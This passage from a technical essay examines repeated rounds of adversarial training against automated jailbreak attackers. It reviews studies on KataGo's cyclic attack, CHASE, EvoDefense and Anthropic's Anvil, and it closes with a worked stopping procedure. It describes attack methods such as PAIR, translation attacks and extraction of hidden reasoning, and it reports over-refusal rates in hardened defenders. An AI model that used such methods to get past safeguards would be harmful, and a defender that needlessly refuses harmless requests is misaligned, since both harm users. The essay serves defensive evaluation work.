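The population mattered more in the final stage. Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. The table shows how often adaptive attacks succeeded at each stage.

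| Defender | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% |
| Co-trained with current opponents | 28.1% |
| Co-trained with current and past opponents | 25.8% |
| After imitating the stronger models | 0.2% |

Part of the last improvement comes from the stronger models' skill. But with the same teachers and the same amount of data, examples collected under attack from the population worked better than standard ones. Every defender was tested against the same attacker, with the same weights, so the 0.2% doesn't show how well an attacker trained against the final defender would do.

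### Which opponents to keep

The simplest rule is to keep only the few most recent opponents, but it can discard the one that matters most. In the relapse example from the section on measurement, a developer who kept only the latest two attackers would lose A1, which does best against the newest defender. A2 is more expendable because A3 does better than A2 against all three defenders. The table's equilibrium gives A1 a weight of 25%, A2 0% and A3 75%.

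Average success can hide differences between goals, so A2 might still have the only tactic that works on a few goals. A developer can store A2, which takes little space if the attackers are small adapters on a shared model, and retest it occasionally without using it in every batch. AlphaStar's evaluators similarly kept updating their estimates of how every saved player would do against the others. Zhang and colleagues periodically test saved models and use the results to refresh the pool of opponents.

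New opponents also need to differ from those already in the pool. Two attackers with different starting points may cover more strategies than ten checkpoints from a single run, which may all share one. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 includes attacks from several separate runs, each with its own speciality, and the same attackers could serve as a training population.

### Weak opponents and the cost of a larger pool

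Each game against a weak opponent replaces one against a stronger opponent. Suppose the defender trains with groups of 16 replies, and fails against 20% of the current attacker's attempts but only 1% of the attempts by each of nine old attackers.

| How the batch is divided | Current attacker's share | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all ten | 10% | 23% |
| Half to the current attacker | 50% | 56% |
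| In proportion to each attacker's success | 69% | 72% |

Weighting the ten attackers equally leaves more than three-quarters of the groups with no difference in reward. Giving the current attacker the whole batch would raise the share of groups with a difference to 97%, but the defender would then get no practice against the other nine. The AlphaStar comparison supports a compromise, though its agents trained for 10 billion steps and its game engine always identified the winner correctly. None of the red-teaming studies compares different weights for old opponents.

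As with replayed failures, favouring the hardest opponents suits the defender better than the attacker, which could use most of its attempts on models it never breaks. Weighting opponents by x(1 − x) is safer for the attacker, with a few attempts reserved for defenders that still seem unbreakable.

Each extra opponent also requires more testing. When both populations grow from ten models to eleven, the payoff table gains 21 cells. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies this kind of testing as the part of the method that uses the most compute. Training games can supply some of the estimates, but only for pairs that play each other during training. Lanctot and colleagues proposed another way to reduce testing. They fix the number of models in advance, train them in parallel against slightly outdated copies of one another, and update the weights from the results without storing a full table.

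Opponents that keep learning need far more computing power than frozen ones. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 specialised processors for each. By the end, their league also contained almost 900 frozen players, which needed computing power only when they played.

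## What repeated rounds have achieved, and when to stop

No theorem guarantees that training a language model in rounds will make it robust, so the evidence has to come from finished runs. Nearly all of them produced defenders that resist the attacks they trained on, but the runs differ in how the final defender was tested. Some replayed earlier attacks, which shows whether the defender still resists them. Training a new attacker against the final defender tests whether that resistance extends to other attacks.

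*MART*, Meta's 2023 multi-round study, relied mainly on fixed prompts. Ge and colleagues reported that after four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies on adversarial test sets had fallen by up to 84.7%, while helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. This is a large gain, but fixed prompts can't adapt as the target changes.

### Nine rounds of Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) took on a much harder test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where they tried to harden KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. The adversary uses the cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's failure to recognize when a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger.

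Go should favour the defender because KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent has few legal moves each turn, and the game has no equivalent of over-refusal. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

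The cross-play table from Tseng and colleagues looks like the example of steady progress in the section on measurement. With at least 16 visits (positions searched per move), the program usually beat the adversary it had just trained on and all earlier ones. The adversaries beat all earlier versions of the program. The researchers think the program could still defend against old attacks because its training data kept games from every round.

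They then trained a new adversary against the final program alone, starting from an early checkpoint of the original adversary. This training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, a level at which KataGo is already superhuman. It had found another version of the cyclic attack. To a human, the versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program's defence didn't carry over from one to another.

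After the nine rounds, the new adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the unhardened program at that setting. More search was not a complete defence, because the last adversary from the nine-round run, which had trained for longer than its predecessors, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Some of the middle rounds would have misled a developer deciding when to stop. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the programs they had trained on, which made those programs look robust. But the final adversary beat all three programs, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs were no more robust than the last one and that their adversaries had become stuck during training.

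KataGo's developer had separately added hand-made cyclic positions to the program's ordinary training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

These results may overstate the danger to a commercial language model, because the adversaries could query the program's network while choosing their moves. The program also faced only one adversary per round. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied set of attacks, or a population method such as PSRO, might do better.

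### Three iterations of CHASE

CHASE, the system of Markasserithodi and colleagues, went through three iterations of attack and defence with language models. It scores each exchange with StrongREJECT, a measure that gives credit for harmful detail as well as for getting past a refusal:

score = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The variables c and s rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5. The table averages results over two sets of harmful requests. Its last column gives the mean score of five published attack methods against the defender produced in that iteration. Against the original model, these methods' mean score was 0.479.

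| Iteration | CHASE attacker: share not refused | Convincingness | CHASE attacker: score | Published attacks: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 4.79 | 0.47 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.38 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

The raw attack success rate, which counts any reply that isn't a refusal, rose by half, but the replies became much less useful to an attacker. On BeaverTails, one of the two sets, the share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 52% to 82%, while the average quality of the replies fell from 94% of the maximum to 16%. Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping its original intent. The defender may also have changed how it declines. Its reward favours refusals that steer the user towards safe information, and a judge might not count these as refusals.

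The published attacks lost 43%, 23% and 10% of their original score in the first, second and third iterations. Such losses must eventually shrink because the score can't fall below zero, but Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinkage as a sign that the game is converging. As a share of the score remaining before each iteration, the losses were 43%, 40% and 29%, so the slowdown appears only in the third iteration of a single run.

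A weakening attacker could produce the same slowdown. By the third iteration, most of its successful attacks drew vague replies, so they may have taught the defender little. The attacker's scores are a partial check on whether it weakened. If each attacker was scored against the defender it had trained on, the attackers from iterations 2 and 3 faced the defenders from iterations 1 and 2. From the first of these defenders to the second, the score of the published attacks fell by 40%, while the retrained attacker's score fell by only 9%. On JailbreakBench, the other set of requests, the retrained attacker's score barely changed, from 0.311 to 0.306.

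The attacker seems to have regained most of the effectiveness that the published methods lost, which is hard to reconcile with a defender approaching full resistance. A cross-play table would show whether the attacker was improving. Nobody trained an attacker against the final defender, so the defender's score of 0.115 measures only its resistance to five existing methods.

Those methods vary in strength. PAIR, which rewrites its attack after each refusal, still averaged 0.25 against the final defender, more than twice the overall mean. Scores for translation attacks on JailbreakBench rose instead, from 0.040 on the original model to 0.115 after one iteration, and stayed above 0.10. These scores are low, but hardening had introduced a small weakness that two further iterations didn't fix.

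The choice of attacker for the final test can change which defender looks better. In an ablation, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained another defender in the same way as the main one, but on attacks written by PAIR. Its scores against PAIR were 72% to 87% lower than the original model's, while the main defender's were 20% to 28% lower after one iteration. Over all five methods, though, the PAIR-trained defender's mean reduction was only 29%, compared with 43% for the main defender, so testing with PAIR alone would have favored the defender with narrower protection.

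### Where EvoDefense levels off

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports results after 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds, but these are rounds of revision on a single request. A small guard model rewrites a suspicious request as a safer prompt for the target. A scorer rates the target's reply, and if the rating is too low, the guard tries again with its earlier failures in its input. The guard's weights stay frozen.

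Averaged over four open-weight targets and five attack methods, the attack success rate was 47.3% with no defence, 4.1% after one round, 2.1% after two, and 2.0% after both five and ten. Some results got worse between rounds. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that collects its own strategies, succeeded on 4.4% of requests against one target after two rounds and 6.6% after five. That is a rise from 14 successes to 21 out of 320 requests, which could easily be chance.

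The design partly explains the levelling off. The loop ends once the scorer accepts a reply, so extra rounds can't correct an unsafe reply accepted by mistake. The attacks were also fixed, because Li and colleagues had generated them against the undefended targets and then replayed them.

In a separate test, AutoDAN-Turbo could adapt to the defended system for up to 20 iterations. It succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests, compared with 31% to 45% against the undefended targets. This is good evidence that the defence makes attacks harder. But Li and colleagues had trained the guard partly on attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo, so the method wasn't new to it. Attacks also took 15 to 17 iterations on average, close to the limit, so a higher limit might have produced more successes.

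| Test of the final defence | Rounds | Adapted to that defence? | New to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues: adversarial test sets | 4 | No | Prompts were |
| Tseng and colleagues: last adversary of the run | 9 | Yes | No |
| Tseng and colleagues: newly trained adversary | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues: five published methods | 3 | Some did, within an attack | Yes |
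| Li and colleagues: replayed attacks | 1 to 10 revisions | No | Partly |
| Li and colleagues: AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive defence loop | Yes | No |

### Adaptive attacks on other defences

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears in defences that were not built in rounds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

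*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar gap. Several defences worked well against fixed attacks but did much worse once the attacks were adapted to them. DeepMind then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacks its automated system found. This made the model harder to hijack, though not immune, without a notable loss of general ability.

More recent models show the same pattern at lower rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models re-examine every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Attacks that revised themselves after each reply accounted for most of the models' remaining failures.

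### Anvil and successive classifiers

Anthropic's Anvil provides some of the few figures comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on successive versions of one defence. Anvil runs many copies of the company's model Claude in parallel. Each copy probes a protected model and revises its approach after every reply. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports Anvil's results against several versions of a classifier that stops users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning.

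| Measure | Early version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The request counts show how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. Misses on replayed attacks fell almost eightyfold, but the number of requests an adaptive attacker needed rose only three- to fourfold. A team that relied on replayed attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. The figures from real traffic suggest the improvement also helped outside the laboratory, although Anthropic cautions that it changed other protections over the same period.

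Anvil measures how many requests are needed for a given result, which can distinguish two versions of a strong defence even when their success rates don't, since a fixed number of attempts may fail against both. Anthropic also built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using it cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. Because the library starts from known strategies, it is better suited to comparing versions than to finding unfamiliar weaknesses.

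### Whether extra compute favours attack or defence

In the nine-round Go experiment, finding different attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them, and after nine rounds the program was still vulnerable to a new one. The new adversary took less than 5% as much compute to train as the program. This is consistent with the factor of 18 because the program's total includes the training that made it superhuman, while that factor compares only the two halves of the hardening procedure.

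Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that additional compute helped attackers more than it helped defenders using adversarial training, in every model they studied. The trend for larger models was more favourable to the defender, and they think it could eventually give defence the advantage.

A better attacker can also cancel several rounds of hardening at once. In a campaign to extract hidden reasoning, human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial success, according to 智东西, and Anvil sent 435. If each revision of a defence tripled the number of requests an attack needed, it would take five revisions to make up for that 235-fold difference. The comparison is rough, because the number of requests before a first success depends on luck, but other attackers do improve between rounds even when the developer's own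 attacker doesn't.

The same report shows the effect with the defence held fixed. Anthropic's previous automated system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks against protected models, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. A developer who had only the older system would have estimated the defence's failure rate at 60% when it was at least 95%.

### What a plateau can show

An attack success rate that has stopped falling is as ambiguous as one that is still falling, because the defender may have reached the limit of what the method can teach it or the attacker may have stalled. AdvGRPO's rewards settled after about 500 steps, which shows that its two models had stopped gaining on each other but is little evidence of how either would perform against a different model. The nearly steady improvement across OpenAI's saved checkpoints also involves only attackers with related training.

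A plateau at a low success rate does show that one kind of attacker, with a given budget, now rarely succeeds, which is useful to know if real attackers resemble it. In a cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and protected model and reported 11 successes, nine of which relied on help from a less protected model. The safeguards looked strong judging by the other two, but Anvil then broke all 24 combinations in the full set, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find each first success.

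A stronger attacker won't necessarily find everything a weaker one does. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic said it had met its goal of building an automated system, Anvil, that matched or outdid the people it pays to find jailbreaks through its bug bounties. When researchers sorted samples of attacks from Anvil and the humans into 54 strategies, both had used 30, only Anvil had used six, and only the humans had used 18. Those 18 were less effective on average, but a model hardened solely on Anvil's attacks would not have been trained against them.

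The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming but needlessly refused many requests. An updated version was similarly robust on synthetic tests and added only 0.38% to the refusal rate. In a public challenge, 339 people then exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a single universal jailbreak.

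### A stopping procedure

Another round is worth running if it reduces what a new attacker can do by enough to justify its cost. The training attacker's success rate doesn't measure that, since it can fall when the attacker gets stuck, as it did in Go. The developer therefore needs a separate check:

1. Before training begins, set aside a group of goals and fix the judge, the number of attempts per goal, the limit on over-refusal and the smallest improvement worth another round.
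2. After each round, replay the attacks that worked in earlier rounds. If too many work again, put them back into training.
3. Measure refusals on harmless requests that the defender hasn't trained on, and reject any version that exceeds the limit.
4. Freeze the defender, train several new attackers against it with a fixed budget, and test them on the held-out goals.
5. Continue while the new attackers' success rate falls by at least the chosen amount. Stop when it has failed to do so over two rounds.
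6. Test the version to be released once, with goals and an attacker that played no part in the earlier decisions.

A new attacker shouldn't always start from an untrained model, because it may learn almost nothing, as happened against GPT-5.6-Terra, and then the result reveals little about the defence. Tseng and colleagues started their new adversary from an early checkpoint that could already beat the original program when that program searched only one position. A language-model developer can likewise keep one moderately trained attacker out of the rounds and start every new attacker from a copy of it. The budget and the starting point must stay the same across rounds, because changing either could change the result.

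The last step guards against choosing a version that merely did well on the tests used to choose it. For example, in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an AI agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, to restore the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. Over 12 hours, the agent trained a series of candidates and tested them on 338 questions. A rule excluded any candidate that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points.

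The chosen candidate met that limit on the questions the agent could reuse. The judge also graded it on 337 new questions, three times each. On the 116 harmless ones, it recorded needless refusals in 25 of 348 gradings, or 7.2%, compared with none for the starting model. With so few questions, the true rate could still be below 5%. The safety gain was clear, since harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 gradings to one.

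### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer holds out 200 harmful goals and trains three new attackers against each version of the defender, giving each attacker 20,000 training attempts. A goal counts as broken if at least one of the three succeeds on it within ten attempts. The developer also replays 1,000 old attacks, of which at most 50 may succeed, and sends 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, of which the defender may refuse at most 20. A round is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of broken goals by at least ten.

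| Defender | Goals broken by the training attacker | Goals broken by new attackers | Old attacks that work | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 160 | – | 10 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 130 | 20 | 12 |
| After round 2 | 62 | 98 | 90 | 14 |
| After round 3 | 36 | 70 | 15 | 16 |
| After round 4 | 20 | 66 | 12 | 18 |
| After round 5 | 18 | 68 | 14 | 27 |

After round 2, both attack measures are still falling, but 90 old attacks work again, which the first two columns don't show. The developer returns these attacks to the training data, and a round later they no longer work.

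In round 4, the new attackers' count drops by only four, although the training attacker's count drops from 36 to 20, which would look like a success on its own. Suppose the defender now resists 14 of the new attackers' goals that it used to fail on and fails on ten that it used to resist. The standard error of the net change is about √(14 + 10) = 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of six goals to a gain of 14. A worthwhile gain of ten is still possible, so the developer runs another round.

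By the end of round 5, the new attackers have regained two goals. Suppose 15 goals have become safe and 13 unsafe over the two rounds together. The net gain is two, with an interval from −8 to 12. Two worthwhile rounds would have saved at least 20 goals, well above that interval, so the developer stops. The interval accounts for chance differences between goals but not between training runs. If the three attackers differ widely, the developer should train more of them before deciding.

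The round 5 version refuses 27 harmless requests, which is over the limit, so the round 4 version is the candidate for release. The developer now gives it to human testers with 200 previously unused goals, and they succeed on 84. The developer should report this 42% success rate along with the testers' budget. The training attacker's 10% would be badly misleading, and even the new attackers' 33% is too low an estimate for human testers.

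Stopping here means giving up a procedure that no longer helps while the defender still fails on a large share of goals. The developer can find out why progress stalled by adding the new attackers' successes to the training data and running one more round. If three further attackers, started from a different checkpoint, then break only 40 of the 200 held-out goals, the old training attacker was limiting progress, and more rounds with a more varied set of attackers are worth running. If they still break about 65, the developer should try something else, perhaps a larger defender or a separate classifier that screens its replies.

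Each of these checks takes 60,000 attempts for training and 6,000 for testing, or nearly 400,000 over the six versions in the table. Running the new attackers every second round would halve that total. Waiting until the training attacker levels off would reduce it further, but in this example it would have hidden the wasted fourth round.

With a much stronger defender, the new attackers might break none of the 200 goals. If the held-out goals are a fair sample, the 95% upper limit on the share they could break would then be about 1.5%. If they also broke none of 2,000 goals, the limit would fall to about 0.15%. Neither figure would apply to an attacker with a larger budget or a strategy that the three attackers had not discovered.
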